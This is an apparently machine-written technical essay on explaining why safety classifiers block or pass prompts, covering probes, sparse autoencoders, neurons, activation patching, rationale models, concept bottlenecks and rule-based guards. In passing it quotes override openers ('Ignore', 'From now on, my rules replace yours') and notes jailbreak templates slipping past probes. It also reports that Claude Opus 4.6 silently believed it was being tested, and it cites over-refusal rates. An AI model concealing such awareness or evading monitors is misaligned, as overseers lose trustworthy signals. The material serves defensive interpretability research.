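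Some evidence suggests that models have an advantage in describing themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether privileged access to its own workings lets a model learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. The researchers found that it generally does, including when the task is to say which parts of an input influenced the output. Most studies of guards lack this comparison with an outside explainer.

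The main limit of this training is that correct answers take a lot of work to produce and don't stay correct. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* points out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the particular model's decisions change when the input changes. Developers therefore can't reuse a set of correct explanations for another model, or even for the same model later in training. If an operator retrains a guard so that "Ignore" no longer affects it, every training example that gives "Ignore" as the reason becomes wrong.

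Developers can train a guard to report influences they have thought to test, but the training examples won't include shortcuts that nobody has suspected. A guard could also learn to mention every suspicious word, which would raise its acknowledgement rate but tell operators very little. A useful test would therefore include cues that have no effect on the verdict and penalise the guard for naming them.

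## Explanations taken from the classifier's internal workings

Planted cues can reveal only the influences that testers thought to check. Engineers with access to a safety classifier's network can also record its hidden states, alter some of them, and see whether the verdict changes.

An explanation of this kind should identify the internal quantities that produced the verdict, describe the inputs that activate them, and report how changing them affects the verdict. For the blocked request about column 3, it might read: "One component in layer 12 raised the unsafe score. It responds to commands that open with 'Ignore' or 'Disregard', whatever follows. Replacing its output lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.20." A matched phrase provides at most part of the information in the second sentence.

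Tools for studying a classifier's internal workings differ in what they can establish. A linear probe shows that hidden states contain particular information. Sparse autoencoders and analyses of single neurons identify smaller parts of those states that people can name. Activation patching and causal tracing test whether a part affects the output.

### Information that a probe can find

Suppose a probe on a guard's hidden states can classify with 98% accuracy whether a prompt opens like an injection attack. The hidden states then contain that information, but the guard's verdict may not depend on it. A probe could probably also identify the prompt's language from the same hidden states, but that wouldn't show that the guard blocks prompts for being in English.

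If the probe is itself the guard, its weights are part of the true explanation, because they turn the hidden states into the verdict. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three test sets for probes on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and concludes that a linear classifier can separate the safety information already present there. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of this model's hidden states needs about 4,100, so their success is weak evidence that the information is linearly separable.

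*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, applies a linear probe to all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected. The probe's predictions determine which exchanges go to a second stage, which averages the probe's raw score with that of a small separate classifier. If the probe gave +3 and the classifier −1, the average would be +1, and the system might block an exchange that the classifier alone would have passed. Explaining that block would require looking inside both Claude Sonnet 4 and the classifier.

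Knowing a probe's weights also doesn't tell us what in the text produced the hidden states. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not just the Injection*, found that text lengths and position in the conversation, without any hidden states, were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test for injection probes. They then added harmless examples to the training data, including the same conversations without the injection. Across six models, the false alarm rate on injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27%. An operator who took an alarm from the earlier probes to mean that the model had detected an injection would often have been wrong.

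Wording can mislead probes in the same way. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one probe's accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 100% to 27.5% on versions that controlled for phrasing and trigger words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests respond "only partly" to anything beyond a prompt's words. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

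A probe's failure to find something is equally hard to interpret. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that use only the final token's hidden state. They detected at least 99.2% of the harmful requests in one standard set, but when requests from another set were wrapped in jailbreak templates, the probes missed a substantial share. The information they missed might have been present at earlier tokens. Position also mattered in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), which compared probes with a model's own refusals at the same false alarm rate. One linear probe caught 7.4 percentage points more than the refusals at one position and 5.6 points less at another.

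### Features with names

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of a few entries from a long list of directions:

h ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i.

Here d_i is the fixed direction for feature i, a_i is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. For any token, almost all the a_i are zero. Researchers read the texts where a feature is strong and give the feature a name, such as "violence".

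The approximation can matter a great deal. A guard's margin here is its raw number for "unsafe" minus its raw number for "safe". The score of 0.62 for the column 3 request corresponds to a margin of +0.49. If the guard computes this margin as a weighted sum of its last hidden state, each feature contributes its strength times a fixed weight. The numbers below are invented.

| Part of the hidden state | Contribution to the margin |
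|---|---|
| Feature named "instruction override" | +1.20 |
| Feature named "computer processes" | −1.86 |
| All other features and constants | +0.25 |
| What the autoencoder failed to reproduce | +0.90 |
| Total | +0.49 |

Without the unexplained part, the margin would be −0.41 and the unsafe score 0.40. The named features alone would therefore explain a "safe" verdict, even though the guard blocked the prompt.

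*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a display for exploring such features in text classifiers. For each feature, the display shows example texts, the classifier's predicted probabilities at different feature strengths, and the classifier's right and wrong predictions on texts that contain the feature. In the paper's example, a feature of a news classifier responds to sports statistics. For a guard, the display might reveal a feature for spreadsheet commands that accompanies many false alarms, but that feature might only occur alongside their cause.

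Feature names can also be wrong. *SAFER* (2025) studied a reward model by selecting the features that differed most between preferred and rejected replies. GPT-4o then rated each feature's relevance to safety, and the researchers labelled those with the top rating as safety features. The labels therefore depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of what the reward model computes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a naming error, although it also confirms that features generally activate in the contexts their names suggest. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a description that predicts one feature's activations may also fit unrelated features. It calls for tests on new examples that distinguish a feature from its neighbours. A feature named "violence" that responds equally to "kill the man" and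 "kill the process" is probably detecting the word "kill" rather than violence.

A list of active features can omit the reason an attack got through, even if every feature is named correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared features of harmful requests before and after a jailbreak was added. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 25 of the most relevant features became weaker, and only six were active on any of the jailbroken training examples. If a guard behaved similarly, its "safe" verdict might result from a feature that should have been active and wasn't. The paper calls interpreting single features as mechanistic explanations "quite challenging".

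### What readable neurons would change

A neuron is a unit inside a layer. It computes one number from a token's hidden state, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that number, and adds the result to the hidden state. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated ideas. A 2023 automated study found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

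Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this view was mistaken. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

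Later work supports much of the claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised "expert" parts of another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In the same study, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model given a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Explaining a guard's false alarms would require much harder predictions, such as whether a neuron responds to "kill the man" but not "kill the process".

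For guards, the main benefit of using neurons instead of autoencoder features would be exactness. A transformer's hidden state is the sum of its starting values and what the attention heads and neurons add, so an engineer could assign the unexplained +0.90 to actual components of the guard. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, so an exact description need not be longer.

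The description may still be too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many in total. A safe-or-unsafe verdict might depend on far fewer neurons than predicting the next word, but nobody seems to have counted them in a guard model.

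Descriptions of when a neuron activates can also omit what it does. One neuron in Shone and Dunlap's study adds the name "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". A useful description of a guard's neuron would therefore have to cover both what activates it and what it contributes to the verdict.

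In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using a language model's neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A guard made from one such neuron would be easier to explain than an ordinary guard, but less accurate.

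### A patching experiment

In activation patching, an engineer runs a guard on one prompt but replaces some of its internal activations with those saved from a run on another prompt. The LR-Guard experiment replaced activations at many positions and in every layer at once. Replacing the activations of one component at a time can show where an effect comes from.

For the running example, the engineer first runs "Skip the noise in column 3 and kill the process that is still running" and saves the output of every attention head and neuron. This prompt scores 0.10, a margin of −2.20. The engineer then runs the version with "Ignore", which scores 0.62, and inserts one saved output at a time. The effect of each replacement is the share of the gap that it closes:

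share = (m_Ignore − m_patched) / (m_Ignore − m_Skip),

where m is the margin. All the results below are invented.

| Output taken from the "Skip" run | Margin | Unsafe score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.49 | 0.62 | 0% |
| Head A, layer 12 | −1.39 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Neuron B, layer 18 | −0.41 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Head A and neuron B | −1.39 | 0.20 | 70% |
| A head chosen at random | +0.45 | 0.61 | 2% |
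| Every head and neuron | −2.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

The shares for A and B add up to more than 100% because their effects overlap. Replacing B's output as well as A's makes no further difference, which suggests that B responds to "Ignore" only through A. The other 30% of the gap comes from components the engineer hasn't yet found.

With a threshold of 0.5, replacing A's output is enough to unblock the request. The engineer can also do the reverse and insert A's output from the "Ignore" run into the "Skip" run. If the score rises from 0.10 to 0.35, A's output has a large effect but isn't enough to cause a block by itself.

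The engineer needs to test more prompts to find out what activates A. If A responded strongly to "Ignore the typo in line 4" and "Disregard the old invoice" but weakly to "From now on, my rules replace yours," that would be good evidence that A detects a few opening words rather than attempts to override instructions. The engineer could then write the explanation given earlier for the column 3 block, and a developer could test whether new training examples reduce A's response to harmless commands.

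In causal tracing, the engineer disturbs the numbers that represent the word "Ignore" until the verdict changes, then restores the original internal values one component at a time to find which ones bring the original verdict back. When Wang and colleagues used this method on ConsisGuard, the attention heads involved in its rationales only partly overlapped with those involved in its verdicts. The researchers don't assume that the heads they selected explain all of the guard's behaviour.

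A simpler test sets a feature to zero. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) defines a feature's safety criticality as

SC(f) = refused prompts that the model answers once f is zero / all refused prompts on which f is active.

The paper calls a feature causally validated if this value is above zero, which is a low standard. A feature that changed one refusal in 200 would qualify, even though it would explain almost none of the others. A value of zero also does not rule out a causal role, because if two features can each cause a refusal, as with "stab" and "poison", removing only one changes nothing.

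Patching can also produce false positives. The critical survey of sparse autoencoders cites a finding that a patch can reproduce an output through normally dormant components. For example, an inserted value might change the verdict by activating a neuron that stays at zero on both the "Skip" and the "Ignore" prompts, even though that neuron played no part in the original verdict. An engineer should therefore check that a component's output differs between the two unmodified runs before including it in an explanation.

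### Experiments on guards and refusals

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), the most detailed study of guards' internal workings, examines threats that guards miss in long texts. The researchers hid unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe texts that 15 guards caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points.

The researchers then examined six of the guards at the point where each produces its verdict. Between the shortest and longest texts, the attention weight on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, and the average margin shrank. When they instead filled the text with copies of the unsafe passage, the margins did not fall systematically. This suggests that the harmless text diluted the unsafe passage, and that length alone was not the main problem.

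Attention weights alone are doubtful evidence, but Chen and colleagues also changed them. They selected the 5% of heads whose attention most consistently favoured the unsafe passage and multiplied those heads' attention to it by two, four and eight. The share of unsafe texts caught rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads lowered the share slightly. The selected heads therefore influence verdicts, but they seem to account for only part of the failure, since showing the guards the unsafe passage alone raised the share caught by 22.5 points.

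These results support a kind of explanation that highlighted words can't give, such as "The guard passed this threat because 30,000 harmless words around it reduced its effect on the verdict." They also suggest splitting long texts into chunks and blocking any text with an unsafe chunk. When Chen and colleagues did this, with settings chosen for each text's length, detection scores rose by an average of 22 points over five test sets.

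*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) is a study of refusals in six chat models. The researchers compared pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, such as instructions for making a "bomb" and a "model". They called attention heads that shifted their attention to the harmful word "harmful detection heads". They also identified neurons and later heads whose output pointed in the direction that distinguishes refusals from helpful answers.

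Removing the detection heads or the neurons weakened the later heads' contribution to refusal more than removing random components did. But this contribution is an internal measure, so the experiment doesn't show how many refusals would have become answers. A second experiment measured behaviour more directly. Strengthening all three groups raised the average share of safe responses under one type of attack from 43.2% to 69.7%, as judged by Llama Guard. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks by 1.7%.

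The name "harmful detection head" may be too strong, because a head that only reacts to the word "bomb" would pass the selection test as easily as one that detects a dangerous purpose. Chu and colleagues could tell the two apart by testing harmless pairs such as "kill the process" and "stop the process". If a head also shifts its attention to "kill" there, it detects alarming words, and describing it as recognising harm would repeat the guard's mistake of confusing such words with harm.

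### A proof about the final step

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that a guard will flag every harmful text in a defined region. They trained three guards, from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and worked with the last hidden state before the verdict. At that point, the unsafe probability depends only on a weighted sum z. The team drew a box around the hidden states of known toxic texts and calculated the lowest possible value of z inside it:

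z_min = b + Σ_i min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i).

Here w_i is the guard's weight for the i-th number in the hidden state, l_i and u_i are the box's lower and upper limits for that number, and b is a constant. If the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, and the limits are 1 to 2 for the first number and 0 to 1 for the second, the lowest z is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives an unsafe probability of 0.73. This proves that the guard flags every point in the box at a threshold of 0.5, but the proof fails at 0.8.

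It failed on all three guards for every type of box the team tried. The team can't convert the points where it fails back into text, so those points may not correspond to any real prompt. But some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, so a single box around all of those texts was bound to fail. An ordinary test on the same texts would have found the same misses.

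The team also replaced the boxes with a statistical model of where toxic texts fall and calculated how much of that distribution lies above the threshold. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. A higher percentage does not mean a better guard, because a guard that blocked everything would score 100%. Llama had a lower percentage than GPT-2 but separated toxic from harmless texts far better, with an AUROC of 0.994 compared with 0.823. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its percentage to 100% but reduced its accuracy on 200 test texts from 90% to 70.5%.

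Even a successful proof would reveal little about why the guard blocks a request, because it starts from the last hidden state and doesn't cover the network that produced that state. Suppose the column 3 request ends up inside a certified box. The proof guarantees that the guard will block it, and the guarantee holds even if the word "Ignore" is what put the request there.

### Hidden states described in words

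A list of attention heads and neurons is of little use to most people who want to know why a guard blocked a prompt. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a language model at Anthropic to describe hidden states in ordinary text. A second model tries to reconstruct the hidden states from the description, and training rewards both models for accuracy. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which the team corroborated with other methods.

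Interest in such tools is growing because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-standing focus on fully decomposing models to nearer-term safety work, including monitoring internal activations. One reason is that models may do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, as guards that reason in latent steps already do.

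Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. If the second model learns to ignore a sentence, the first can invent that sentence without making the reconstruction less accurate. For the column 3 request, a description might be: "A command to override instructions, typical of an attack. The user is a student." An engineer could delete the second sentence and reconstruct the hidden state again. If the reconstruction is just as accurate, the sentence may be invented.

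Like a probe, even an accurate description can pick up information that the verdict doesn't depend on. To check, the engineer could change "a command to override instructions" to "a routine command", have the second model turn the edited description into a hidden state, and patch that state into the guard. The engineer would also patch in a reconstruction from the unedited description as a control, because an imperfect reconstruction could change the verdict by itself. If the guard still blocks the request in the control run but passes it after the edit, the changed words described something that affects the verdict.

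## Classifiers whose verdict must pass through the stated reason

An engineer can edit a description of a guard's hidden state and patch the edited version back in to check, after the fact, whether the described information affects the verdict. Some designers try to make such checks unnecessary by computing the verdict from the stated reason. A blocklist works this way, but it can match only strings of characters. LEG, the guard that highlights words, does not work this way, because its verdict head uses the whole prompt regardless of which words its word head marks.

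Other designs fall between these two. Their neural networks pick out words, score named concepts or answer questions about the policy, and a final step turns the results into a verdict. In the strictest versions, the final step receives only those results.

### A second model that receives only the selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two networks. The selector reads the whole text and marks each word as kept or dropped. The predictor receives only the kept words and returns the label:

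selected words = selector(text)

label = predictor(selected words).

Training rewards the pair for correct labels and penalises long or scattered selections. The training data doesn't indicate which words people would choose. If such a guard passes only "kill the process" from the request about column 3 to its predictor, the predictor can't have used "Ignore".

The two networks are hard to train together because each word is either kept or dropped, so small adjustments have no gradual effect. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, therefore trained them separately. They trained an ordinary classifier on full texts and used its attention weights or gradients to score each word. They then kept the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken run of words, up to a fixed share of the text, and trained a second classifier on these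 snippets alone. The scores don't have to explain the first classifier faithfully, because the snippets are meant to explain the second classifier.

The table shows F1 scores from their tests, with the best version of each design.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film opinions, single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
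| Medical trial results | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

With separate training, performance dropped by 0.01 to 0.09. The drop was largest on single sentences, which average 17 words, about the length of the column 3 request. A guard for short prompts might have a similar drop, though none of these datasets contains safety prompts.

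### What a selection can hide

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't readily explain why it selected a particular snippet. The main cause of a verdict can therefore stay hidden, as in this invented example.

| Prompt begins | Words passed to the predictor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Ignore the noise in column 3" | "kill" | Unsafe |
| "Skip the noise in column 3" | "kill the process" | Safe |

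The predictor's verdict is reasonable in both rows given the displayed words, which are all it received. But the verdict changed because "Ignore", which is not displayed, made the selector drop "the process". *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general weakness of trained selectors, which may omit the features that control how a model treats the rest of the input.

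The choice of words can also signal the label regardless of their meaning. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy case in which the selector works out the label, then passes on the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The predictor only has to detect which end of the text the word came from. For the column 3 request, the guard would display "Ignore" with an unsafe verdict or "running" with a safe one, and neither word would explain the verdict.

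Yu and colleagues found signs of such a code. They trained Lei and colleagues' design on reviews of how beers look, with penalties for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector tended to pick colours, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", probably because most of the reviews begin with one. It could then use some colours to signal good reviews and others to signal bad ones. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read everything. To discourage the code, Yu and colleagues added a third network that predicts the label from the words left out, and trained the selector to make those predictions fail. Accuracy rose to 80.4%. In one negative review, the original selection included "yellow" and "no" on its own, while the new one included "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

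The code can arise even if the words and labels are unrelated in the original data. Suppose every review contains a full stop, but the selector happens to pick it mainly from positive reviews. The full stop then predicts a positive label in the selected text, and training strengthens this pattern. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show an example where the entire displayed reason for a positive verdict is a full stop. They say they cherry-picked this example.

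They also trained a selector to pick a random 10% of each review and a predictor to classify the fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a classifier trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same kind of fragments. The selector's choices contained no code here, and the high accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, so the experiment mainly shows how readily a predictor learns meaningless patterns. Their second experiment is better evidence of a code. They trained an attacker network to pick words from each review that would make the predictor return the wrong label, and it often succeeded. Some reviews probably contain both real praise and criticism, which would have helped the attacker. When they trained the predictor to treat the attacker's words as uninformative, the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, which is chance.

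Tests can miss these codes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two methods for building selections that deliberately encode the label. At every length from 10 to 100 tokens, one of the methods passed a test meant to expose such codes.

In all these cases, the displayed words remain faithful to the predictor. If it returns "positive" because it received a full stop, then the full stop is its reason. But the classifier also includes the selector, which chooses those words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) argues that a powerful selector can make the decision itself and encode it in the words it chooses, so trusting its selection is no different from trusting an ordinary black box.

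According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), Jacovi and Goldberg have proposed reversing the order, so that the model classifies the full text first and then adds words to a selection until the selection alone leads to the same verdict. This removes the need for a code but gives up the guarantee that the verdict depends on the stated reason. In "a way to stab or poison him", either verb might be enough for the verdict, so the selection could contain the one the model didn't rely on.

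### Verdicts computed from named concepts

A concept bottleneck replaces the selected words with scores for concepts that people can name. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, one network g turns the input x into concept scores, and a second function f turns those scores into the label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to hate speech and the replies that oppose it. Its concepts are adjectives, and a language model rates how well each one describes a text.

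Concept scores can leak, meaning they can carry information other than the concept they name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard scores the concept "threatens a person" and computes its margin as 10 times that score, minus 2.

| Prompt begins | "Threatens a person" | Margin | Unsafe score | Unsafe score if the concept is rounded to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Skip the noise" | 0.05 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
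| "Ignore the noise" | 0.35 | +1.5 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Neither request threatens anyone, and both concept scores are closer to "no" than to "yes". The first network has raised the score slightly in response to "Ignore", and the second function has learned to associate a slight rise with danger. The display would show a possible threat as the reason for the block. Rounding both scores to "no" removes the signal, so both requests pass.

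*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this remedy on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the label, so a model relying only on the concepts could do no better than guess. The model's accuracy was still high with graded scores, but fell to about 50% with yes-or-no concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) warns that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take, so rounding may not always be enough. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, and a model could learn to use some of them to pass on other information.

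Developers can easily overlook leakage because it doesn't lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples, so that "has wings" might be attached to a picture of a lorry, and retraining the model. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should drop to chance. An earlier design that learns concepts without human labels failed the related tests and leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. These tests used images, but a guard's developers could shuffle the answers to policy questions in the same way.

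*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models include a side channel that leaks information past the concepts, and that closing it can substantially reduce accuracy. That loss is likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. A guard with no concept for prompt injection would either miss those attacks or detect them through a concept with another name.

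### Category scores combined by logical rules

*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) starts with a separate classifier for each category, such as violence or self-harm, and combines their scores through written rules. One kind of rule connects a category to the verdict ("if violence, then unsafe"), and another connects two categories ("if instructions for self-harm, then self-harm"). People write the rules, and training sets a weight for each.

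The guard considers every combination of true and false for the categories and for "unsafe". It gives each combination μ the value

F(μ) = Π_i P(μ_i) × exp(Σ_j w_j),

where P(μ_i) is the classifiers' probability for each true-or-false value, and the sum covers the rules that the combination obeys. The final score is the share of the total that belongs to combinations in which "unsafe" is true.

Suppose the column 3 request scores 0.9 for violence, because of the word "kill", and 0.4 for "unsafe". The only rule, "if violence, then unsafe", has a weight of 2.3, which multiplies a combination's value by about 10.

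| Violence | Unsafe | Classifiers' probability | Obeys the rule? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | Yes | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | No | 0.54 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | Yes | 3.60 |

The final score is (0.40 + 3.60) / 5.14, or 0.78. If the violence score were 0.1, the final score would be 0.42. An operator can therefore calculate exactly how much the violence score contributed through the rule, but the calculation doesn't explain why the violence classifier returned 0.9 for a request to stop a program.

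The score of 0.4 for "unsafe" comes from a classifier that judges the prompt directly, without naming a category, so the verdict doesn't have to pass through the named reasons. If this direct score were 0.8 and the violence score only 0.1, the final score would be 0.81. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard would block the prompt, but no category would explain why.

The rules did not reduce accuracy in Kang and Li's tests. Over six datasets, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.869 with the rules and 0.816 for a system that took the highest score from the same classifiers. The rules also added little time. The guard took 1.35 to 1.45 seconds per input with them and 1.34 without, and the logical step in the faster version took 0.006 seconds.

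The guard also flagged an average of 98.7% of harmful prompts under a set of jailbreak attacks, compared with 74.7% without the rules. That comparison is less convincing because the test contained only harmful prompts and used a fixed threshold, so a guard that gave every prompt a higher score would have improved too.

### A checklist with an explicit rule

A policy checklist asks a model several narrow questions, and a program combines the answers. Take three questions about a prompt:

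- A: Does it ask for harm to a person or an animal?
- B: Does it ask to stop or change a computer program?
- C: Does that program belong to somebody else?

The rule is:

unsafe if A OR (B AND C).

| Case | A | B | C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The column 3 request | No | Yes | No | Safe |
| The same, with C changed to "yes" | No | Yes | Yes | Unsafe |
| The same, with A changed to "yes" | Yes | Yes | No | Unsafe |
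| The same, with B changed to "no" | No | No | No | Safe |

Anyone can check these rows by hand, without access to the model. There are only eight combinations of answers, so an auditor can also check the entire rule against the written policy.

Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" to C, and the guard blocks the column 3 request. The operator can see that the answer to C is wrong and that correcting it would let the request through, but the record doesn't explain why the model made the mistake. If replacing "Ignore" with "Skip" changes the answer to "no", the model is still using the old shortcut to answer C. The operator still has to run that experiment, but on one narrow question instead of the whole verdict.

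*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that judges a chatbot's response together with the user's prompt. It scores each question from the probabilities of the words "True" and "False", much as other guards score "safe" and "unsafe". A logic program then applies the rules. In one published example, the chatbot had apparently refused the harmless prompt "How do I blow up a balloon?" The system gave a probability of 0.867 that the response was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was benign. It multiplied these to get the probability of a needless refusal, about 0.54, and recommended a helpful answer because the result exceeded 0.5.

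In another example, a user asks how to get someone else's official record. The model put the probability that the request was harmful at 0.060 and the probability that the response was harmful at 0.107. The product was 0.006, so the system took no action on the response, although the test labels the request unsafe. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the error to the model's answers, not the logic that combines them, and suggest adding questions about other people's records and the user's authorization. They also consider the label debatable, since the response only directed the user to the proper government office.

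They tested the system on XSTest and compared it with a language model that judged each response against the same policy in a single step.

| System | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Needless refusals on safe prompts | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 22.0% | 2.0% | 12.3 |
| Single judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

The checklist let through one harmful response, compared with 12 for the single judge, but it also led to 36 needless refusals, compared with 13. Another language model scored the results. The times include writing and revising the response, not just screening. The rules also don't strictly determine the chatbot's final answer, because the chatbot receives their results as instructions and, as Chatterji and colleagues note, may follow them only in part.

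Other systems differ in how strictly they tie the verdict to the answers. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives its judge a checklist and a fixed conversion, in which a total rating of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe. Because the conversion is only part of the judge's written instructions, the judge, a language model, could write a total of 3 and still write "unsafe". Applying the conversion in code would prevent this. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) combines predicted harms and benefits through a weighted formula, but generating these long lists makes it slower than less interpretable guards.

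Plain checklists are also too simple for some policies. If a support assistant must call a human after a customer has complained three times, checking that rule requires counting. A question about refunds may matter only if the customer has bought something. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) therefore turns a written policy into a short Python program. Small language models answer the program's narrow questions, while ordinary code does the counting and determines which question comes next and which part of the text it covers.

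A strong model writes and revises the program before anyone uses it. When a verdict is wrong, the model works backwards through the recorded answers to find which ones would have had to be different for the verdict to be right, as in the table of changed answers above. A second set of models writes new examples on which the program is likely to depart from the policy. Mazza and Levi report the best accuracy in most of their settings, at a fraction of the cost of large reasoning models. The program's verdicts hardly changed between runs, while the reasoning models changed a substantial share of theirs, so auditors can rerun a disputed case through the program and expect the same answers. The four tasks in the study concern customer conversations and the work of AI agents, not harmful prompts, and each has fewer than 400 examples.

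### Translating text into logic

Automated reasoning checks go further by replacing the questions with formal statements that a logic program can test for contradictions. Amazon Bedrock offers these checks for an assistant's responses. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a policy as a set of logical rules and a list of variables. Language models translate the text into premises, which are the facts of the case, and claims, which the program tests against the premises and rules. If a claim contradicts the rules, the result lists those rules in the `contradictingRules` field, according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningInvalidFinding*.

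Suppose a shop's rule is that refunds are available only within 30 days of purchase. A customer writes, "I bought the lamp 45 days ago and it arrived last week," and the assistant promises a refund. The correct translation is:

- Premise: days since purchase = 45
- Claim: refund available = true
- Rule: if refund available, then days since purchase ≤ 30

The three statements can't all be true, so the check returns the refund rule. The returned rule is stronger evidence than a rationale that mentions it, because removing the rule from the policy would remove the contradiction. But if the translation uses the delivery date instead of the purchase date and records 7 days, the program will correctly find no contradiction and the false promise will pass.

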